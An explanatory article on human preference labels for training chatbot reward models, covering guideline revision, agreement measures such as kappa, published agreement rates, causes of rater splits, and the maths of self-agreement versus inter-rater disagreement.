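# Preference disagreements that remain after annotation guidelines are revised

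## How preference labels and their guidelines are made

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text, then learn to behave as assistants. Much of that later training has relied on human judgement. A developer shows a person, called a rater, one prompt and two responses, and asks which response is better. The recorded choice is a preference label, and the written instructions on how to choose are the guideline. Raters often disagree, and developers revise the guideline to reduce the disagreement. Clearer wording resolves some of it, but some remains after every revision, and researchers differ over whether a developer should settle what remains by rule or keep it as data.

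### From a comparison to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Suppose the model writes two versions, where the first is a lively page with dialogue and the second tells the same events in eight plain sentences.

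The rater sees the prompt, both stories and a scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, used a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale had no midpoint for a tie, but raters could declare that neither response was valid, and they had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. One preference label might consist of the choice "Response 1 is slightly better" and the explanation that the dialogue makes the friendship believable.

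A single preference label is of little use, so developers collect tens of thousands. To collect them faster, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, which is six comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

The developer then uses the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that raters preferred tend to score higher. This usually involves the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. The reward model can then score responses that no rater has read.

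In the last step, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting version, partly because the reward model has learned only from text like that version's. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. If enough raters share the taste for dialogue, the assistant will write more dialogue, even for users who would have preferred the eight plain sentences.

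Training on preference labels can have a large effect. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

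### The guideline and its revision

Raters without a guideline each apply their own idea of "better", which the developer may not share. This happened in an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the raters thought the resulting summaries were good but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to close that gap. Their guideline for judging summaries of Reddit posts lists six qualities in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They didn't specify how much more the higher qualities count. They told raters that there are no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another, and that raters would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

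Other guidelines do set priorities for when criteria conflict. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the InstructGPT raters who produced training data put helpfulness first, while those who did the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater could therefore correctly give the same pair opposite labels in the two jobs. Guidelines also include rules for particular tasks. Wang and colleagues told raters of multilingual conversations to penalise a response in the wrong language, and raters of code to check for adequate comments.

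Nobody writes a good guideline at the first attempt. Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, lay out the usual round of revision, for text labelling in general and not for preference data in particular:

1. The team drafts short definitions of the labels, including an "I don't know" so that nobody has to force an unclear case into a category.
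2. At least two experts label the same sample, perhaps 40 to 50 documents, without seeing each other's work.
3. The team calculates how far the experts agree.
4. The experts go through the cases on which they split and look for the definition that misled them.
5. The team rewrites the guideline, sometimes adding a category or merging two, and the same experts label again.

In the experience of Boudoua and colleagues, two rounds are usually enough. They call a kappa of 0.6 acceptable but recommend at least 0.8 (kappa is a measure of agreement, explained below).

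Preference projects follow much the same loop, with much more discussion. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training in which they learned, for some pairs, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could measure agreement and show raters the cases they had disagreed on. Raters also wrote down what they thought a summary meant before they saw the original post. This revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would have missed.

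Sometimes the best revision is to replace a question. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

The loop relies on agreement between raters, which is easy to over-interpret. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that raters may agree because they all misunderstand an instruction in the same way. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion clearly raises agreement, but the percentage doesn't show whether the researchers noticed something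 they had first missed or one of them simply persuaded the others.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure of it is percentage agreement, the percentage of items on which their labels match. Self-agreement is how often one rater repeats a label on seeing the same item again.

In a hypothetical example, two raters judge the same 100 comparisons, with ten pairs of responses for each of ten prompts. Each pair has one response from a new model and one from an old model.

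| | Both prefer new | Both prefer old | Raters split | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched models | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| New model much stronger | 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 |

In both rows the raters match on 90 pairs out of 100. But two people who never read the responses would also match on some pairs by luck, and kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard definition, due to Jacob Cohen:

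κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

Suppose the ten splits divide five and five. In the first row, each rater then prefers each model 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

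In the second row, each rater prefers the new model 93 times and the old model 7 times. Chance agreement is now 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87, and kappa falls to roughly 0.23. Two people choosing "new" at random 93% of the time would agree on about 87 pairs, so the raters' 90 is only a small improvement. Agreement is poor in the unusual cases where a rater prefers the old model. At least one rater did so on 12 pairs, but both did on only two of them.

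James notes that statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels on the working records of AI systems. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct".

A low kappa of this kind depends on how the developer records the choice, so it does not prove that the raters were careless. Suppose the screen had shown the new model's response on the left half the time, and the developer had recorded "left" or "right" instead of "new" or "old". The second row's labels would then split about evenly, and the same judgements would give a kappa of about 0.80. It is sensible to ask for both figures and the counts behind them.

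Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are related to kappa but work with more than two raters. Alpha also works when some labels are missing. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales and counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

### Reported agreement rates

In the 2019 project, authors and raters agreed 44% of the time on one task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. These rates are much lower than later ones, but the raters were choosing the best of several texts, which produces fewer chance matches than choosing between two.

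Stiennon and colleagues showed raters two summaries at a time and gave them far more training, and the raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one subset, the raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed among themselves (73%). Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who labelled their training data. A second group, hired without a screening test, reached 77.3%, so the screening had not led to higher agreement. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. The company had chosen its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and never filtered them by agreement.

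The wording of the question affects agreement rates. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when crowdworkers judged the two separately, but 61.65% when they were asked for a single overall preference.

Agreement rates from 2025 and 2026 vary much more widely, and the task seems to explain a good part of the variation. The highest rate comes from a task that barely involves preference. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked answers to Brazilian university entrance questions against yes-or-no criteria and agreed 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.820. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters compared items along four stated axes, with two kinds of tie available, and kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. Raters for *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) judged replies in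 conversations about dementia care and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 over 400 pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed on 56.0% of pairs, with an alpha of 0.118.

HelpSteer3-Preference seems to be an exception to this pattern. Its raters gave general preferences on everyday prompts, code and science questions, in many languages, yet its weighted kappa is 0.890. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and later filtering of the labels. They collected three to five labels for each pair and kept the three closest together. If those three were still more than two points apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important.

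If five raters answer −2, −1, −1, +2 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first response, the procedure keeps the first three labels and drops the two from raters who clearly preferred the second. The remaining labels look nearly unanimous. Weighting also raises measured agreement, because it treats −1 and +1 as a small disagreement even though the two raters chose different winners. So 0.890 is a fair description of the released labels, but a poor measure of how often the original raters disagreed.

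The treatment of ties can shift an agreement rate just as far. Suppose two raters pick the same winner on 60 of 100 pairs and opposite winners on 15, and exactly one of them calls a tie on the other 25. Agreement is 60% if the researcher counts those 25 pairs as mismatches and 80% if the researcher leaves them out. Stiennon and colleagues left out cases of indifference when they compared raters with researchers. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, offered "tie" as a third answer, and their human raters agreed between 76.67% and 80.00% of the time. They described this as higher than the 60 to 75% common in earlier work. The agreement may well be better, but their raters were three doctoral students with research interests in computer science, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

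The firm that manages the raters may also affect the labels. Wang and colleagues used two firms, and raters from one mostly gave firm verdicts, while ratings from the other clustered around "slightly better". The firms' training might explain this difference, though the second firm's prompts may also have been easier. The choice of pairs also matters within a single project. In the summarisation work, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A figure such as "73% agreement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were, what they compared, which rules they followed, and which labels the researchers had already discarded.

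### What human labels are for in 2026

Models now do much of the judging. Jin and colleagues took all the preference labels in their training set from GPT-4 and used people only to check a sample of 300 pairs. The models they tried mostly agreed with one another around 90% of the time or more, well above the human rate. But agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI raters about 64%, though the AI raters were models that are now old. Developers also score responses against lists of separate criteria, called rubrics, which are one way to force agreement.

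Human preference labels still have two main uses, one of which is to supply training data where no program can verify the answer. A computer can check a proof or run code, but Wang and colleagues observe that it cannot check whether a story is engaging. They also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models.

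The other use is to test the model judges. In the dementia-care study, a model's preferences matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs. In the study of persuasive arguments, the model matched the majority 72.0% of the time, while individual raters matched each other only 56.0% of the time. The model's figure can be higher because a majority vote smooths out individual differences, and the model never had to match the raters who were outvoted. Model judges did badly in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), which tested them on pairs of replies to hateful posts. When both replies answered the same post, the best kappa between any model and the human labels was 0.245, for coherence. The best kappa for suitability was 0.035.

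## What it means for a disagreement to persist

A disagreement persists when careful raters who understand the guideline still disagree after the developer has fixed its unclear wording. With the two bear stories, for example, one such rater may still prefer the lively page with dialogue while another prefers the eight plain sentences.

The definition is narrow because a split label looks the same in the data whatever caused it. Raters also split because someone clicked the wrong button, the guideline was vague, or one of them overlooked a mistake, and agreement rates count all of these together.

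### Slips, gaps and missed errors

The simplest case is a slip of attention. A rater who has judged two hundred pairs since lunch prefers the recipe on the left but clicks the one on the right. She would correct herself if she saw the pair again.

Labelling slips are hard to identify one at a time, but many of them together can form a pattern. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined sentiment labels on political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Raters most often confused "negative" with "neutral" (1,448 cases), and this remained the most common confusion from batch to batch. The paper attributes it to indirect criticism, which can pass for a plain statement. In batches five to seven, agreement (kappa) fell and raters confused every pair of labels more often. That looks like "autopilot" labelling, since tired raters make all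 kinds of mistakes. A steady confusion between two labels may not reflect a preference disagreement, however, because a vague guideline could also produce it.

A disagreement caused by a gap in the guideline doesn't have to persist. Suppose the guideline asks for "concise" responses, and a user wants to know how to get red wine out of a carpet. One response lists three steps, and the other adds a line on why each step works. One rater takes "concise" to mean short, while the other takes it to mean free of waste and doesn't think the reasons are waste. Both raters are careful, but the writer of the guideline had one meaning in mind and can end the disagreement by stating it.

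*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes the same distinction for natural language inference, a task in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Raters may disagree because the guideline doesn't cover cases where the second sentence is a question, and clearer instructions can fix that. They may also disagree because a sentence has two legitimate readings, which clearer instructions can't change.

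The last case is a factual error that one rater missed. A user asks for a short history of the Berlin Wall, and the better-written response puts its fall in 1991. One rater knows that it fell in 1989 and marks the response down, while the other enjoys the prose and doesn't notice. The guideline needs no revision, because the disagreement ends as soon as someone points out the error.

Missing information can divide experts too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' assessments of model responses to health questions. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, but hardly changed (1.01 times) when the medical uncertainty was irreducible. Irreducible uncertainty may have made little difference because physicians who know a question has no settled answer can still agree that a response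 should say so. Missing information had a real but small effect, explaining only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The remedy depends on the cause. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity, which calls for more context, from disagreement, which calls for tighter instructions, reference examples or discussion.

The hardest distinction is between a gap in the guideline and a persisting disagreement, because a new rule can always force matching labels. If a developer added "prefer the shorter story", the split over the bear stories would vanish, but the rule would be a new decision rather than a clarification of what the guideline already meant. One way to tell the two apart is to ask each of the guideline's writers about the case separately. If they all give the same answer, the raters had found a gap. If the writers also disagree, or admit that they would have to make a new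 decision, better wording alone won't help.

### What clarification achieves

In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) tested how Meta's Llama models completed harmless sentences about people whose names suggested different ethnic groups. They sorted 21,504 outputs into six categories, including "answer", "refusal to answer" and "harmful refusal", which is a refusal whose explanation is itself prejudiced. Two of the researchers labelled each output, and a third settled any disagreement. They had no written guideline until partway through the labelling. For one model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, they disagreed on about 8% of outputs before the guideline and about 3% afterwards.

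The guideline may not have caused the whole drop in disagreement. The raters labelled different outputs before and after, and the later batch may have been easier. They had also had more practice by then. The raters were the researchers themselves, so they understood the guideline better than hired raters would have, and there was no comparison group working without it. The percentages are also not corrected for chance, and matching labels were likely because 74% of this model's outputs were plain answers.

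For this model, Chehbouni and colleagues count 93 splits between "partial answer" and "failure to answer", 66 between "answer" and "partial answer", and 45 between the two kinds of refusal. They don't say how many came after the guideline. Many look fixable with a clearer guideline. In one output, for example, the model congratulates Flynn on a film role and suggests what the role might be, but never fills in the blank. A sentence about unfilled blanks would settle how to label that output.

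In another output, Tanaka had never been to Lebanon because he was too busy with his job as a ninja. A rater with an East Asian background called this harmful, but a North African rater did not. The labels alone can't show whether this is a persisting disagreement about what counts as harm or a missed error, where the second rater didn't notice the stereotype and would have agreed once someone mentioned it.

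Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, clarified their guidelines before the main round of labelling. Their benchmark, ANT-A, has seven tasks with 1,500 items each and guidelines adapted from commercial work. Ten professional raters first labelled about 50 items per task. The team collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guideline. Five of the ten raters then labelled each item independently.

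| Task | Possible labels | Guideline length (characters) | Items where at least 4 of 5 raters agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bill | 31 | 9,236 | 86.1% | 0.84 |
| Type of commercial image | 24 | 7,668 | 82.5% | 0.81 |
| Identifiability of an image | 3 | 12,487 | 62.3% | 0.59 |
| Match between image and text | 3 | 3,907 | 89.9% | 0.56 |
| Topic of a social media text | 15 | 27,529 | 44.8% | 0.45 |
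| Privacy of disease information | 2 | 4,499 | 80.1% | 0.39 |
| Medical terms in a text | 22 | 4,624 | 61.1% | not applicable |

Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 across the six tasks where it could be used. For medical terms, where raters mark stretches of text, the team used another measure. Kappa is a poor guide here to how much disagreement remained. The disease task had the lowest kappa, yet at least four raters agreed on 80.1% of its items, not far below the 86.1% for bills. The published figures imply that two raters agreed on roughly 76% of the disease items, when chance alone would give about 60%. Bills have 31 categories, so chance agreement is much rarer and a similar rate of agreement gives a far higher kappa. This supports James's recommendation to report the distribution of labels alongside any coefficient.

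The social media task is different because agreement was low on both measures. Raters had to place texts averaging 2,700 characters into one of 15 categories, and a text that long can easily fit several. A bill is usually a few words naming a shop, and the guideline provides an "Others" category for unclear ones. So the number and balance of the labels explain part of the range in agreement, and how often an item fits two categories explains much of the rest. The social media guideline was also by far the longest, but its length may not have caused the low agreement, since hard tasks probably get longer guidelines.

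Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining splits reflect real difficulty rather than unclear rules. They reason that unclear rules should scatter raters across the labels, but only about 1% of items had no dominant label. This evidence is weak because five raters choosing between two labels always produce a majority, and a gap in a guideline would often divide raters between two labels without scattering them.

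In the study's own example, three raters classed a payment to the Leisure Tea House as "Food & Dining", which covers beverages, and two as "Culture & Leisure", which covers bars and card rooms. One line about tea houses would end the split. That line would fill a gap the pilot had missed if the company already had an answer in mind, but would be a new decision if it didn't. The team didn't have the raters relabel the pilot items under the revised rules, so the study can't show how much disagreement the clarification removed.

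### Ten causes of split preferences

Neither project asked raters which of two chatbot responses they preferred. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied these preferences using individual labels from two datasets whose labels had previously been public only in merged form. They wanted to challenge the practice of treating split labels as noise when training reward models.

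One dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters from a pool of 189. Raters chose a response or a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. The other, HelpSteer2 from Nvidia, has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters from a pool of roughly 1,000. These raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

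*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair of responses as diverging when raters disagreed on which was better, excluding pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. For pairs where each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, the figures were 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, so which dataset is more divided depends on how strong a disagreement must be to count.

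To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Advice on a gold or silver necklace in 356 words or in 53 | 38% | 44% |
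| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
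| Refusal for lack of ability | A sum in garbled spelling, which one response declines and the other attempts | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A number theory question to which one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

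The columns add up to 161% and 162% because one pair can have several causes. For example, a long response may also have more headings and more mistakes. The categories were not easy to apply. Three of the authors independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, just under the 0.6 that Boudoua and colleagues call acceptable. Alpha, calculated with partial credit for partly matching sets of causes, was 0.68 and 0.62.

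Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The table makes the splits hard to dismiss as noise, because the responses often differ in ways that reasonable people care about. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, and the raters never confirmed them. None of the ten categories covers slips of attention, and a reader who looks for a difference in length between two responses will usually find one, even if the split came from a wrong click.

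No one revised a guideline and asked the raters again. Some verbosity splits might disappear if the guideline specified how much detail the developer wanted. The "errors" row combines raters who missed a mistake with raters who saw it and thought it minor, and only the second group has a disagreement that could persist. So 39% and 24% describe the splits in which a developer would have to look for persisting disagreement, not how often disagreement persists.

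### The item, the format and the raters

If some pairs of responses were inherently divisive, they should divide raters however the developer asked the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, checked this with 720 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. They recruited 33 graduate students and had two of them judge each pair in two formats at different times. In one format, the students scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither.

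Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. But the students disagreed about mostly different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two judgements were at least three points apart, which happened for 9.8% of items when students gave scores and 13% when they compared. The overlap between the two ambiguous sets, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.25. Two unrelated sets of about those sizes would overlap at a little over 0.1, so a few items were ambiguous in both formats for reasons other than chance, but most of the ambiguous items were ambiguous in only one.

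Individual students gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time. Two different students making comparisons agreed 59% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and clear reversals by the same student made up about 12%.

These results count against the idea that ambiguity is a fixed property of a pair, but they don't settle the matter. Raters sometimes change their minds by chance, and with only two raters per item, one student's change can move an item into or out of the ambiguous set. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately kept the instructions generic and didn't define "quality", so a student might have thought mainly about safety when scoring and about tone when comparing. A stricter guideline could have made the two sets more alike.

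*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* seems to point the other way. It attributes 81.8% of the variation to the particular case and finds only small differences between individual physicians. But that 81.8% is what remains after the analysis accounts for other sources of variation, so it includes slips and chance as well as anything truly divisive about a case. The features the researchers tested left most of it unexplained.

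It is safer to describe a disagreement as persisting for particular raters, under a particular guideline, and on a particular question. For example, two raters might disagree when asked which of two bear stories is better but agree when asked to score each story, since both could give both stories a 4.

### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

When raters disagree, many projects ask a more senior person to choose the correct label. This produces a clean dataset but doesn't show why the raters disagreed. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a collection of 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety, two reviewers settled 489 disagreements. They sided with one rater 164 times, with the other 245 times and with neither 80 times. They didn't record their reasons, so nobody can tell which disagreements were mistakes and which were differences of judgement. The reviewers also used the guideline to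 check the 511 posts on which the raters had agreed, and changed 23.5% of those labels.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, developed a method that leaves more of the decision to the raters. They tried it on natural language inference, with four raters and 500 items from a collection known for disagreement. It has two rounds:

1. Each rater labels every item, choosing more than one label if necessary, and writes a one-sentence explanation for each label.
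2. At least a month later, each rater sees all the labels and explanations for an item, without names and including their own, and judges whether each explanation makes sense for its label.

A label counts as an error if every rater who gave it now rejects their own explanation. If at least one of them still endorses their explanation, the label stands, even when other raters chose a different one. When two different labels both stand, the disagreement is human label variation, meaning that both labels are plausible.

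In one item, raters read that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. Two answered "neither", because the text gives a lowest price but no highest price. One said that the $5 claim contradicted the text, and one said that it followed from the text. In the second round, the last two rejected their own explanations, so only "neither" remained. Two other raters still accepted the explanation for "contradicts", so a majority vote among the other raters would have kept a label that its own author had withdrawn.

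Over the whole dataset, alpha rose from 0.35 in the first round to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that their own writers had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that a majority of the other raters accepted. Some rise is expected because the method removes labels that people no longer defend. The remaining variation is more informative. After raters judged their own explanations, the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so many items still had more than one defensible label. The method also classified 129 of the 878 different labels that items received in the first round, or about 15%, as errors, so the original splits were a mixture of error and variation.

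Weber-Genzel and colleagues didn't test the method on preference labels, but adapting it would be fairly easy. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference already write a short justification for every choice, so most of the first round is already done. In the second round, the rater who overlooked the wrong date for the Berlin Wall would read a colleague's explanation and probably withdraw their choice. The rater who clicked on the wrong recipe would find an explanation that didn't fit the label. The two readers of the bear stories would presumably both stand by their choices.

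The two raters who understood "concise" differently would also stand by their choices, because each had a sensible reason. The method alone would not identify the cause, so a developer would have to read the explanations and notice that both relied on the same word in the guideline. Raters might also give way to a confident explanation or defend a poor choice out of pride, although hiding the names and waiting a month should reduce both risks.

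## When raters disagree with themselves

A rater may prefer the livelier of two bear stories today and the plainer one two weeks later, even though she reads both carefully each time and the guideline hasn't changed. If a developer collects only one label from her and one from a colleague, her change of mind will look like a disagreement between the two raters. Few projects ask a rater to judge the same pair again, which is the only way to distinguish a change of mind from a disagreement between people.

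### Why self-agreement limits inter-rater agreement

Suppose two raters judge the same pair of responses. The first chooses response A with probability p, and the second with probability q. A p of 0.8 means the first rater would choose A about eight times in ten if she could judge the pair afresh each time.

She contradicts herself when she chooses A and then B, or B and then A. The probability of this is 2p(1 − p), and for the second rater it is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two is:

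p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

The raters disagree with each other when one chooses A and the other chooses B, which has the probability:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Subtracting the average self-disagreement from this leaves p² − 2pq + q², which equals (p − q)². Therefore:

expected inter-rater disagreement = average self-disagreement + (p − q)²

Suppose two raters judge the same pair of responses, one preferring the first response with probability p and the other with probability q. If all their judgments are independent, the chance that they disagree with each other equals the average chance that each would disagree with themselves on a second judgment, plus (p − q)². Two raters will therefore disagree with each other at least as often, on average, as they disagree with themselves, and only the (p − q)² term comes from a difference between them.

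| p | q | Average self-disagreement | (p − q)² | Inter-rater disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% | 0% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 30% | 4% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Squaring makes moderate differences between raters hard to see. The raters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 differ by 0.2, which adds only four percentage points to their disagreement.

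The derivation assumes that p and q stay the same across occasions and that every choice is independent, so neither rater remembers an earlier answer or copies the other. With more than two options, the result still holds if (p − q)² becomes half the sum of the squared differences over all the options. It also holds for averages over many items, so a researcher can apply it to a project's overall agreement rates.

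In a 2026 study described below, people repeated 68% of their choices. If the probability p of choosing the favored response is the same for every pair, this corresponds to p = 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose four raters each choose response A over response B with probability 0.8. They all choose A about 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and all choose B about 0.2% of the time (0.2⁴). They disagree the other 59% of the time, even though all four have the same probability of choosing A.

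Real pairs vary, but this changes the figure very little. Self-agreement would also be 68% if raters were certain about 36% of pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64%. Four such raters would split on 56% of pairs, and any other mixture gives a figure between 56% and 59%.

So a count of split pairs can't by itself prove whether people differ. Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of MultiPref pairs as diverging, which is lower than four identical raters would produce here, although their definition treats ties and slight preferences differently. Four raters with firm and opposite tastes could also produce 39%.

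The formula also gives a minimum for self-agreement. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so under the same assumptions they must have agreed with themselves at least that often. The 68% self-agreement rate therefore does not hold for all raters.

### What happens when raters see an item again

The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered details about them. Participants judged pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair drew on personal details the participant had supplied. The scale ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

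Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 51 times (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%).

With only 75 judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% would run from about 57% to 77% if the judgements were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people made them. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 330 independent repeats. The gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

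All 75 original choices named a winner, so a participant who switched to the tie option, "about the same", counted as failing to repeat the choice. The paper doesn't report how many did this. If half of the 24 failures were switches to a tie, only 12 of the 75 choices were reversed, and the calculation with p = 0.8 exaggerates how often people reverse a choice because it allows only two answers.

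The researchers compared the 74% self-agreement rate with the accuracy of their reward model, which correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences. They describe the model as approaching the raters' own consistency. But a model can predict raters' choices more often than the raters repeat them. A rater who chooses A with probability 0.8 repeats her choice 68% of the time, while a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, because its prediction doesn't change. With 74% self-agreement, the best possible accuracy ranges from 74%, if all the instability comes from pairs where raters are equally likely to choose either option, to 85%, if every pair is equally unstable.

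Participants judged only their own queries, so the study has no inter-rater figure to put into the formula. Both figures exist for simpler language tasks. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) asked 30 American crowdworkers to label 50 items from each of four datasets, and to do so again two weeks later. Sixteen finished both rounds. In two tasks they judged whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neither. The other two were natural language inference and deciding whether an expression refers to anything ("it" in "it is raining" does not).

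In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) analysed hate speech labels from 22 German speakers fluent in English, who labelled 96 texts twice, two to eight weeks apart. Half of the repeated texts were in the other language the second time, and switching languages did not lower consistency.

The last column below applies the formula to the published rates.

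| Task | Inter-rater disagreement | Self-disagreement | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 |
| Natural language inference | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 |
| Referring expressions | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 |
| Hate speech | 35.8% | 25.5% | 10.3 |

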